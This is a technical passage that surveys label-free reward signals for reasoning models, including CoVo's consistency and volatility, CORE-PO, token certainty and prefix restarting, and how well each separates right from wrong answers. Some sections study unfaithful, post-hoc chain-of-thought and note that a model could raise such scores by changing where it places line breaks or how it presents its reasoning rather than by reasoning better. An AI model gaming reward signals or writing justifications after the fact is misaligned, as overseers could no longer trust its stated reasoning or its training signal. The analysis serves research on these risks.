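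Hammoud and colleagues tried this with seven open models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The largest gain in accuracy was 13.33 percentage points, which is four problems in a set of 30, and the largest loss was 6.66 points, or two problems. With so few problems, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The answers varied less on problems that the original path had solved. They also report that the most frequent answer was never wrong when the original answer was right, which can't be true if accuracy fell for some models. They didn't change the models' parameters, but they suggest using this kind of consistency in training.

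If a long solution already proposes an answer at several points, new endings may be unnecessary. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025) uses a language model to divide a solution into subthoughts, each of which must contain a proposed answer. Reading the subthoughts in order shows how the answer changed. The prompt also gives that model the correct answer, so this version suits analysing solutions but would need changes to serve as a label-free reward.

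### Signals that need no rival answers

A program can also prompt the model to judge whether its own reasoning is right. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, do this to catch bad reasoning behind popular answers. Their example is a multiple-choice question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. In one reasoning path, the model correctly concludes that the water is frozen and chooses 0°C, but wrongly treats the other three options, including 32°C, as boiling points. Rewarding this path could teach the model that water boils at 32°C.

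Their method, CORE-PO, shows the model a question and a path's reasoning, asks whether the reasoning is correct, and takes the probability that the model replies "true". It does the same for the answer and multiplies the two probabilities. If the reasoning gets 0.8 and the answer gets 0.9, the path scores 0.72. The method then trains the model to prefer higher-scoring paths over lower-scoring ones, much as ScPO does with votes. Jang and colleagues also consider asking about each statement separately and averaging the results. But reasoning with a fatal mistake can still get a high average. For example, statements scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7. In their main experiments, they ask about the whole reasoning at once.

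The table shows accuracy when the model writes a single path, always taking the most probable token. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, and level 5 is the hardest level of MATH.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 84.2 | 84.5 | 32.4 | 22.6 |
| | Votes | 85.7 | 86.0 | 33.7 | 25.1 |
| | CORE-PO | 86.8 | 87.5 | 35.5 | 24.6 |
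| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 90.0 | 89.1 | 30.6 | 45.4 |
| | Votes | 91.0 | 91.0 | 34.3 | 49.6 |
| | CORE-PO | 91.3 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 49.6 |

CORE-PO did better than votes on the science questions but not on the hardest mathematics. This makes sense because the answers to four-option science questions are easier to guess, so a right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning. The GPQA result needs some caution because the model had trained on most of the test questions, though without their answers. The training questions came from GPQA's main set, and the test questions came from its extended set, which contains the main set.

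CORE-PO depends on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes. A model that mistakes 32°C for a boiling point may also answer "true" when asked whether it is one. The distance has the same weakness, since the model would also favour answers that follow from that error.

Another possible signal is drift in the model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each token. A program could record the activations at the end of each step and measure how far they move from one step to the next, for example as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This would require neither candidate answers nor extra text. However, a large movement need not mean that the favoured answer has changed, because activations also change when the solution moves from algebra to arithmetic or from prose to a formula. Connecting particular directions of movement to answers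 would usually take a trained classifier, and training it to recognise right answers would require answer labels.

### Where the distance can mislead

**D** compares strings of text, and one answer can take several forms. Suppose the first two columns of the example matrix were 1/2 and 0.5 instead of 12 and 15. The favoured answer would seem to change three times, although only the notation would be changing. Merging equivalent answers into one column solves most of this, but the merged column still needs a rule for which form to score. One simple rule is to take the smallest distance among the forms that appeared.

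Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem of notation but often consist of a single letter, so the whole distance depends on the probability of one token. The letter can also contradict the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B correctly worked out a markup of 28%, which was option B, and then wrote "The answer is C." The scaled distance to B was 0.077 after the calculation and 0.182 by the end, close to the 0.2 that would mean no preference among five options. The distance shows that the reasoning favoured B, whereas a vote would count the path for C. But only 9 of 500 paths came close to the right answer and then ended in a wrong one.

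Some models may favour certain letters regardless of the options' content. When Zhou and colleagues reordered the options, their maps and average scores hardly changed. This suggests that such a bias has little effect on averages over many questions, but it could still distort the matrix for a single question.

Step boundaries are another arbitrary choice. Zhou and colleagues normally split solutions into sentences, and found that their maps looked much the same when they also split at commas or merged neighbouring sentences. But a score that counts states is more sensitive to these boundaries than a map is. In the example, two of the four states favour 12. If the third step contained two extra line breaks and the model still favoured 15 at both, the count would become two of six, even though the reasoning was the same. The policy generates the line breaks, so training could teach it to place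 them where they raise the score.

A more serious problem is that once a path contains "so the total is 12", the model can give 12 a high probability by copying it. If the model writes an answer in the first line and then generates a justification to fit it, the path would have small distances to that answer throughout. Zhou and colleagues suggest that high confidence in one answer early on and high agreement across states could be signs of such after-the-fact reasoning, but CoVo treats very similar signs as evidence of a good path. Using only the states before the answer first appears would reduce the effect of copying, but it would not help if the answer was already determined before it was written.

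An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that agreement can be high when the reasoning has no effect on the model's answer. They had Llama-3.1-8B generate random thoughts, joined them into chains for ten AQuA questions, and measured how often the states in a chain favoured the same answer as its last state. With 16 thoughts per chain, agreement averaged 0.75 for chains that ended at the right answer and 0.79 for chains that ended at a wrong one. The same model's real solutions, which had about 21 thoughts each, averaged 0.48. Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment to check whether agreement rises with length, and found that it mostly falls. But the high values probably mean that irrelevant text leaves the model's first guess unchanged, whereas real reasoning changes it.

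Long solutions that backtrack have the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, checked and corrected itself more in its right paths than in its wrong ones. The example matrix could come from a path in which the model pursued 15 in the second step and found the error in the third. The correction is a sign of good reasoning, but the earlier state still counts against the path. The rejected 15 may also keep a high probability for a while because it is in the text. Splitting at words like "Wait", as Hammoud and colleagues do, at least puts the boundaries where the model is likely to change course. CoVo's experiments used ordinary instruction-following models with three to seven billion parameters, so they give little evidence about solutions of this kind.

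### How this differs from a process reward model

A *process reward model* is a separate network that scores each step of a solution. Developers train it on examples of good and bad steps, which often means paying people to label each step. The distance needs neither the extra network nor the labels. A process reward model estimates whether a step is right, while the distance shows which answer the policy favours. If an arithmetic slip leads inevitably to 15, the distance to 15 falls after the slip, but a good process reward model would give the slip a low score. A process reward model also usually stays fixed during training, while the distance changes with every update to the policy.

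Zhou and colleagues also tested a method between the two. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict whether a path was right from its distances and its agreement across states. Training required final-answer labels for only 20 questions per dataset and no labels for individual steps. They used the predictions to weight a vote over ten paths. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 63.0% on AQuA and from 37.0% to 43.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

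The gain was much larger with more paths. For a Llama model with three billion parameters on StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 32% with one path to 68% with 40. But 32% is well below chance on yes-or-no questions, and reversing every answer would have given up to 68%. The classifier may have learned mainly that this model was usually wrong, information available only from the labels.

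## Consistency and volatility of a reasoning path

The distance matrix shows which answer the model favours at each intermediate state of a path. CoVo reduces the matrix to two numbers. *Consistency* is the share of states at which the model favours the path's own final answer, and *volatility* is how late in the path the model last favours a different answer.

### The two formulas

Let τ be a path with T intermediate states, numbered from 0 to T − 1, and let column 0 of its matrix **D** hold the distances to its own answer. Then

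$$\mathrm{Con}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\mathbf{1}\left[D[i,0] = \min_{k} D[i,k]\right]$$

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\max\left\{\,i : D[i,0] \neq \min_{k} D[i,k]\,\right\}$$

In the example matrix, two of the four states (s_1 and s_3) favour the path's own answer, 12, so consistency is 0.5. The last state that favours a different answer is s_2, so volatility is 2/4, also 0.5. If no state does, the set in the second formula is empty and volatility is 0 by convention.

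A program can compute both measures in one pass. It starts them at 0, adds 1/T to consistency at each state that favours the path's own answer, and overwrites volatility with i/T at every other state. Plain-text copies of the CoVo pseudocode can lose the "else" line that separates these updates, and the program then appears to update volatility at the agreeing states. That version would give a volatility of 0.75, the highest value possible with four states, both to the example path and to a path that never deviated. This would contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, who report much lower volatility for right answers than for wrong ones.

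The formula for volatility records only when the last deviation happened. It does not count how often the favoured answer changes, although the name suggests such a count and Zhang and colleagues describe low volatility as minimal deviation towards other candidates. Suppose one path of ten states deviates at states 2, 3 and 4, and another deviates at states 0, 2 and 4. The favoured answer changes twice in the first path and five times in the second, but both have a consistency of 0.7 and a volatility of 0.4. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) counts answer switches directly, along with the tokens a model writes after its answer has settled.

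Both measures also leave out the size of the differences. In the example, the model favours 12 far more strongly at s_3 than at s_1, but each state adds the same 0.25 to consistency. *STEP* (2026) estimates whether a model's answers to multiple-choice questions are correct. It derives a version of consistency that keeps this all-or-nothing count but needs only one path and one forward pass of the model per reasoning step.

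### How the two measures constrain each other

Suppose the last deviation is at state m, so volatility is m/T. Every later state agrees with the final answer, and there are T − 1 − m of them. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Con}(\tau) \;\ge\; \frac{T-1-m}{T} \;=\; 1 - \mathrm{Vol}(\tau) - \frac{1}{T}.$$

Low volatility therefore guarantees high consistency. With 20 states and a volatility of 0.1, consistency is at least 0.85. But a path can have both high consistency and high volatility. If the model favours 12 at the first 19 states and 15 at the last, perhaps while considering another reading of the question, consistency and volatility are both 0.95.

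Many paths meet this bound exactly. If the model first favours another answer, switches once and keeps its new choice, the two measures add up to 1 − 1/T, so volatility adds no information for a path of known length. It adds information only for paths that return to a rival answer after leaving it.

Volatility is also 0 in two different cases. In the first, the model favours the path's final answer at every state, including the bare prompt. In the second, it favours a different answer at the prompt but the final answer at every later state. Consistency is 1 in the first case and 1 − 1/T in the second, a difference of only 0.05 for a path of 20 states. The tests of faithfulness described below depend heavily on the distinction between these two cases.

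### Token certainty, votes and valid steps

A path can have high consistency even if its token entropy is high. The model may spread probability over several ways of phrasing each step, all of which favour the answer 12. The favoured answer can also be improbable. If both answers are one token long and their distances are 3.0 and 3.5, the model gives them probabilities of about 5% and 3%, and the state still counts as favouring the 5% answer.

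Consistency also differs from vote share because it is calculated for each path, so the only path in a group that ends in 9 can still have a consistency of 1. The other paths affect the result through the columns they add to the matrix. If neither path ending in 15 had appeared in the example, the matrix would compare only 12 with 9. All four states are closer to 12 than to 9, so the same path would have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0. Adding a rival answer can lower a path's consistency but never raise it.

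These measures, like the distances they come from, don't check whether a step is valid. A false step, or one that only restates the question, counts in the path's favour if the model favours the path's final answer after that step.

### Four kinds of path

Suppose the correct answer is 12, the only rival is 15, and each path has ten intermediate states.

| Path | Final answer | Answer favoured at the ten states | Consistency | Volatility |
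|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 12 | 15 twice, then 12 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Steady and wrong from the start | 15 | 15 throughout | 1.0 | 0 |
| Right after a late discovery | 12 | 15 eight times, then 12 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Early guess justified afterwards | 12 | 12 throughout | 1.0 | 0 |

The wrong path scores better than the steady path to the right answer, and the path with the late discovery scores worst. The early guess happened to be right here, but a guess of 15 would have earned the same scores.

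Zhang and colleagues argue that one advantage of CoVo over voting is that its reward may avoid a misleading update when every path for a prompt is wrong, because the intermediate states will have low consistency. This works only if wrong paths are inconsistent, which may not be true of paths that misread the problem early.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a task in which the model has to decide how to get to a car wash. In one response, the model compares walking speed, weather and effort, briefly considers where the car might be, and concludes that the person should walk. The reasoning is internally consistent, but the model never works out how the car will get there. With reasoning switched on, the model chose the wrong answer in 85–100% of responses, depending on the conditions. Error rates of 45–95% in an earlier run had made reasoning appear to help, but many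 responses in that run had run out of tokens before giving an answer. If all the paths for a prompt end in "walk", there is no rival answer, so every path gets a consistency of 1.

In one case study from Zhang and colleagues, the model finds the correct answer late in its reasoning. The problem gives three corners of a parallelogram, (5, 3), (6, 8) and (7, 4), and asks for x + y at the fourth corner, where x is greater than 7. The model first treats (5, 3) and (7, 4) as opposite corners, which puts the fourth corner at (6, −1). Because 6 is not greater than 7, it tries a different arrangement, finds (8, 9) and correctly answers 17. Until the correction, the model may well favour 5, the sum from its first attempt. If another path for the same prompt ended with the answer 5, the states before the correction would count against this path.

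A model could improve the scores of such a path without reasoning any better. Suppose the late-discovery path in the table continues for ten more steps that repeat or check the result, and the favoured answer remains 12. The path then has 20 states, and 12 of them agree with that answer, so consistency rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The last deviation is still at state 7, so volatility falls from 0.7 to 0.35. The scores would change by the same amount whether the added steps were useful checks or only repetition.

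### Early answering as a test of faithfulness

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Researchers who study faithfulness use almost the same measurement but draw a different conclusion from it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut solutions short to find out whether the model's answer was fixed before the reasoning ended. They call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model produces it after the conclusion is certain.

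One experiment used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampling 100 solutions per question. The solutions averaged four sentences. The researchers asked the model for its answer with no reasoning, then with only the first sentence of a solution, then with the first two, and so on. They plotted how often these early answers matched the answer after the full solution. The area above that curve is small when the model settles on an answer early and large when later sentences change it.

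For single-letter answers, the closest answer is also the most probable one, so one minus this area is roughly the average consistency. However, Lanham and colleagues compared all the options, while CoVo compares only the answers that some path reached. The table adds this estimate of consistency to five of Lanham and colleagues' results.

| Task | Area above the curve | Approximate consistency | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
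|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.74 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 96 | 96 |

Consistency is highest on ARC Easy, where reasoning made no difference to accuracy, and lowest on AQuA, where it helped most. On the tasks in between, consistency is only weakly related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning often changed the answers but raised accuracy by only one point. Lanham and colleagues caution that being post-hoc is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning to be unfaithful.

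*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses a simpler test that checks the model's answer only at the bare prompt. The model answers without reasoning, and the path scores 0 if this answer matches its final answer and 1 if it differs. The path in the example matrix would score 1, because the model favours 15 at s_0 and the path ends in 12. In CoVo, the same mismatch lowers consistency. The paper notes that a path can pass this test and still contain logical errors, and that asking for only the answer may make the model process the question differently.

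*Drop the Act* (2026) defines the *commitment point* as the first step after which the model gives the correct answer if told to stop and answer, and calls every later step performative. Volatility instead depends on the last disagreement, which can be far from the commitment point. In the example, assuming the model gives its closest answer when stopped, the commitment point comes after the first step. The second step would then count as performative even though it moved the model back to 15. Consistency and volatility concern only timing, which the paper separates from whether the written premises imply the answer and whether the written steps caused the model's internal computation.

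Models often seem to commit to an answer early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when an answer formed inside the model with when it appeared in the text, across nine open models and seven benchmarks. The two times often differed, usually because the model kept reasoning after the answer had formed.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two patterns to expect when researchers steer a model's internal activations towards a wrong answer. The model may invent false premises that support the answer, or state true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Consistency might expose the second pattern, since true premises should move the intermediate states towards the right answer. It probably wouldn't expose invented premises, because they would make the intermediate states look closer to the wrong answer.

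### How far the two readings conflict

CoVo would reward the early guess in the table of four paths for its consistency, but under an early-answering test it would be the clearest case of reasoning that didn't affect the answer. Both readings can be correct, because Zhang and colleagues want to know whether the answer is right, while Lanham and colleagues want to know whether the reasoning produced it. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so an answer it favoured from the start was likely to be right.

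A path can also be perfectly consistent when its final answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose the model gives 12 a probability of 30% at the prompt and 90% at the last state, while 15 falls from 25% to 5%. The model favours 12 throughout, but the reasoning has strengthened a weak preference. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests for this kind of increase by cutting solutions at intervals of a tenth and comparing the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full solution. For nearly all the models and training runs, the probability rose as the model saw more of the solution, and the paper concludes that these models were using their reasoning. Part of the increase could come from copying an answer written near the end. Still, making the same measurement on CoVo's distances would help to distinguish an early guess from gradual reasoning.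 Consistency discards this information because it keeps only the ranking of the answers.

All such measurements are sensitive to where a path reveals its answer. *CRoS* (2026) inserted one answer-revealing sentence at different points in otherwise unchanged solutions, and the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 depending on the position. The paper also trained models on faithfulness scores based on cutting solutions short, after which the models' reasoning contained less useful information and derived the answer less explicitly. Those rewards favour committing to an answer late, whereas CoVo favours committing early, so CoVo may not cause the same damage. But the result shows that a model can raise this kind of score by changing how it presents its reasoning.

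No published study seems to have run early-answering tests on models before and after CoVo training. Zhang and colleagues argue that their reward emphasises the quality of the reasoning over the final answer, but their evidence consists of accuracy, agreement with gold rewards and the diversity of solutions. Judging by the formulas, training should favour paths that settle early, which could mean clearer reasoning, more guesses with justifications added, or both. Researchers could investigate this by applying Lanham and colleagues' truncation test to a model trained with CoVo and one trained with gold rewards, using questions that the original model can't answer without reasoning. If CoVo encourages guessing, its model should settle on answers earlier without becoming more accurate at those early points.

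## How well the signals separate right answers from wrong ones

Rewarding consistency makes sense only if reasoning paths that reach right answers tend to be more consistent than those that reach wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues report averages that suggest they are. On MMLU, average consistency was 0.818 for right answers and 0.236 for wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the averages were 0.889 and 0.274. Volatility was much lower for right answers on all four datasets in the study.

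| Dataset | Volatility of right answers | Volatility of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.271 ± 0.238 | 0.821 ± 0.117 |
| MMLU | 0.310 ± 0.255 | 0.822 ± 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.386 ± 0.268 | 0.867 ± 0.785 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.227 ± 0.195 | 0.761 ± 0.156 |

The standard deviation of 0.785 for GPQA must be a misprint. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a standard deviation of at most √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.34 for a mean of 0.867. A misplaced decimal point seems likely, since the other standard deviations for wrong answers are between 0.087 and 0.156.

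The gaps are large, but the two measures are not independent evidence. For example, a wrong path with the average MMLU volatility and only one switch would need to have a consistency below 0.2.

### Pooled and within-prompt separation

These averages combine paths from many prompts, but training depends on differences between paths for the same prompt. Under GRPO, if a score is uniformly high across the paths for an easy prompt and uniformly low across those for a hard one, every path gets an advantage of zero.

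A small invented dataset shows how misleading the pooled averages can be:

| Prompt | Right paths | Wrong paths | Consistency of every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.15 |

The right paths have an average consistency of 0.825 and the wrong ones 0.225, almost the same averages as on MMLU. But within each prompt, a path's consistency is unrelated to whether the path is right.

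The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right path scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 invented paths but 0.5 within each prompt. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Yunfan Zhou, Ye Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with the same proportions to make this point about token certainty.

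Differences in difficulty probably don't explain the entire gap on MMLU. The invented scores have a standard deviation of 0.225 among right paths and among wrong ones, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.112 and 0.087 for consistency on MMLU. If the scores depended only on the prompt, deviations that small would require about 98% of the paths on a typical prompt to be right, or about 98% to be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with their focus on prompts where the sampled answers differ. So some of the gap probably exists between right and wrong paths on the same prompt, although the averages don't show how much.

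### The advantage of the first guess

Even a gap between right and wrong answers to the same prompt might have little to do with the reasoning. All paths for a prompt start from the same state s_0, which contains only the prompt, and barring ties the model favours one answer there. Paths that end in that answer gain consistency from s_0, and probably from the next few states, whatever their steps contain.

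Suppose the only answers to a prompt are 12 and 15. On every path, the model favours 12 at the first five of ten states and the path's own answer afterwards. Paths ending in 12 then have a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0, while paths ending in 15 have 0.5 and 0.4. Both measures therefore rank every path ending in 12 above every path ending in 15, which gives an AUROC of 1 if 12 is right and 0 if 15 is right. Over many prompts like this, the average within-prompt AUROC is the share of prompts on which the answer the model favours first is right. A model that favours the right answer on 80% of them before reasoning would produce an average AUROC of 0.8, even if its intermediate states contained no other information about which answer is right.

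This could account for much of the result on MMLU, where reasoning barely improved accuracy in the tests by Lanham and colleagues. A fairer test of consistency would compare it with a simpler score, the distance to each answer at the bare prompt. It would also report results separately for prompts where the answer the model first favours is wrong, because on those prompts a path-based signal would have to identify the right answer from the reasoning.

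The evidence has another gap because it omits prompts on which all samples agree, and these include the model's most confident errors. Every path for such a prompt has a consistency of 1, even if the shared answer is wrong. If a fifth of all wrong answers on MMLU came from such prompts, including them would raise the average consistency of wrong answers from 0.236 to 0.39. The average for right answers would also rise, because some of the omitted prompts have unanimous right answers. The omission matters little for a comparison meant for training, since paths with identical rewards produce no advantage, but it matters if consistency is supposed to indicate that an answer is true.

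### Token certainty within a prompt

Yunfan Zhou and colleagues measured how well four certainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, both within and across questions. They used five reasoning models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond. The within-question figure is the AUROC for each question, averaged over questions with both right and wrong responses. The across-question figure is the probability that a question the model gets right more often has a higher average score than one it gets right less often.

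| Score, averaged over the response | Within questions | Across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The logit gap is the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth. Self-certainty here uses only the 20 most probable tokens, while Intuitor's reward uses the full vocabulary.

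All four scores are better at identifying easy questions than at identifying right responses. For both Qwen3 models, negative entropy, which RENT uses as its reward, was at chance in separating right from wrong responses to the same question (0.499 and 0.502). For one of the Gemma models it was 0.666, so a result from one model family may not apply to another.

Pooling responses across questions hides this weakness almost completely. For the logit gap, a right response outscored a wrong one in 58.3% of pairs from the same question and 80.1% of pairs from different questions, counting ties as half. Over all pairs the figure was 79.9%, because about 99% of them came from different questions. In 425 of the 1,290 model-question combinations, the sampled responses were all right or all wrong, so these combinations could not contribute to the within-question average. Removing them from the across-question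 comparison as well lowered the figure for the logit gap from 0.740 to 0.666.

Certainty also depends on the form of the text. Yunfan Zhou and colleagues found that it was higher for digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than for words, and higher for the later pieces of a word than for the first. A reasoning path can therefore score higher because it contains more formulas.

Certainty was also a better guide to which responses were right when measured near the end of a response. Over the first 1,000 tokens, it was informative about a question's difficulty but barely distinguished right responses from wrong ones to the same question. Even over the tokens of the final answer, its average AUROC was only 0.633. CoVo gives early and late states equal weight, so if its distances follow the same pattern, the early states would mostly reflect how difficult the question is.

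### Restarting a path to test it

Path-based signals look better at separating right answers from wrong ones, at least in reasoning models. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each path after 75% of its tokens and let the model write one new ending. Their signal is whether the original answer reappears. Unlike CoVo's consistency, it tests only one point on the path.

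GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones on a set of olympiad-level science problems. With one new ending, a path either reproduces its answer or doesn't, so the AUROC is 0.719, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates. The table shows the within-problem AUROC averaged over this set and three mathematics competitions. P(True) is the probability that the model judges its own solution to be true, and is similar to the signal in CORE-PO.

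| Model | Answer reappears | Self-certainty | Certainty near the end | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Restarting the path gave the best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With Ministral3-14B, the AUROC of self-certainty was below chance on all four benchmarks, so wrong paths usually had higher self-certainty than right ones. Rewarding self-certainty would therefore train this model toward wrong answers at first on such problems.

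The signals separated right answers from wrong ones less well on science problems than on mathematics. Averaged over the five models, the restarting signal had an AUROC of 0.65 on science and 0.70 on mathematics, while self-certainty had 0.48 and 0.53. Wrong answers can also be stable. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 61.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 95.5% of its right ones.

*Landscape of Thoughts* and CoVo found their patterns mostly in models that were not trained to reason at length, and it is unclear whether the restarting signal works in such models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small non-reasoning models and found no within-question signal in the answer-token margin, a measure of how strongly the model prefers its chosen answer token. It suggests that the useful variation is in which chain of reasoning the model writes, and a measure based only on the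 answer token would miss that. This would favour measures like CoVo's, but neither paper tested restarted paths on those models. Neither Iwase and colleagues nor Yunfan Zhou and colleagues measured CoVo's own scores.

### Ranking paths and choosing an answer

Unlike these signals, vote share gives every path in an answer group the same score. If the right answer has the most votes, vote share separates right paths from wrong ones perfectly. In the earlier example of 16 paths, the right answer, 12, came second with five votes. Only five of the 11 wrong paths had a less popular answer, so the AUROC is 5/11, or about 0.45. Within a prompt, how well vote share works therefore depends mainly on whether the most popular answer is right.

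A score can rank reasoning paths correctly and still lead to the wrong answer being chosen. Yunfan Zhou and colleagues give an example with four paths that share a wrong answer and have a certainty of 1 each, and one right path with a certainty of 2. Certainty ranks the paths perfectly, but adding up the scores for each answer selects the wrong one by 4 to 2. The same scores would work well as a GRPO reward, giving the right path an advantage of +2 and each wrong path −0.5.

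Weighting votes by certainty improved accuracy only slightly. When Yunfan Zhou and colleagues sampled 256 responses per question, a plain majority vote was right 78.71% of the time. Weighting each vote by the rank of the response's logit gap over the last 500 tokens raised this to 79.71%, with improvements in four of the five models.

The restarting signal can help more when the right answer is in the minority. Iwase and colleagues prove a result for the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer and an unlimited number of samples. If the model reproduces right answers at rate r_C and wrong ones at rate r_W, and r_C is the larger, the weighted vote finds the right answer whenever its share π of the original paths satisfies

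$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

The rates of 66.0% and 22.3% from the science problems give a threshold of about 25%, compared with 50% for a plain vote. Real problems have more than two possible answers, and the rates vary between problems. In the experiments, the method typically needed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens that plain voting needed to reach its highest accuracy. It helped little when a single path was already almost as accurate as a vote.

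### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the probability that an answer is right, so that answers that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In the invented dataset, scoring every path 0.9 on the easy prompt and 0.1 on the hard one would be perfectly calibrated, but GRPO would learn nothing from it. Iwase and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which the best-calibrated confidence score improved voting the least.

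The entropy of a model's sampled answers, which is low when most samples agree, is a good guide to which questions the model gets right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879 for this signal. But each prompt has only one answer entropy, so it can't rank the reasoning paths sampled for that prompt. Entropy over the tokens of the answer was much less reliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for a single model. The paper also found that rankings mostly carried over to new data but calibration did not, and that combining six signals brought no benefit that generalised.

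A signal can even change direction between reasoning and non-reasoning models. In the paper's weighted combination of the six signals, the fitted weight on the log-probability of the answer was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the four non-reasoning models. For one model with eight billion parameters, the weight was −0.176 with reasoning switched on and +0.129 with it switched off. With reasoning on, a more confident answer was more likely to be wrong when the other signals were equal.

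Agreement is less informative on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and found a rank correlation of 0.31 between agreement and correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence was still better for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, none of these differences is certain. Every signal was weak on AIME, where the majority answer was almost always wrong.

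There is much less evidence outside mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's consistency over repeated questions correlated with accuracy at 0.32 for multiple choice and 0.416 for long-form answers. The model is old, and the result does not show whether consistency could pick out the better of two answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for short factual questions, noting that pooled AUROC rises when a signal separates questions a model knows from those it doesn't. Neither Iwase and colleagues nor Yunfan Zhou and colleagues tested programming or open-ended writing, and He and colleagues point out that many general tasks don't suit voting.

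### From coherence to truth

Agreement between samples is one form of coherence, and researchers have tested more generally whether coherence can reveal what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's hidden activations. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A small classifier, called a probe, reads the activations for each statement and gives it a probability p of being true. Training the probe minimises

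$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

Many properties besides truth also satisfy these conditions. Suppose the probe gives x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a city, and does the reverse for all other questions. Its loss is zero, whatever the right answers are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss this way using any yes-or-no property of the question. They also added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, and found that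 CCS and similar methods often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When the text included a fictional character's opinion of the review, the methods could sort by that opinion instead.

CCS depends on truth being more prominent in the activations than other properties that satisfy the same conditions. The intrinsic rewards have a similar weakness, since a shared misconception can make samples agree just as knowledge can.

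Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, requires coherence across a whole set of labels. It searches for labels y_i for the examples x_i in a dataset D that maximise

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\right) - I(D).$$

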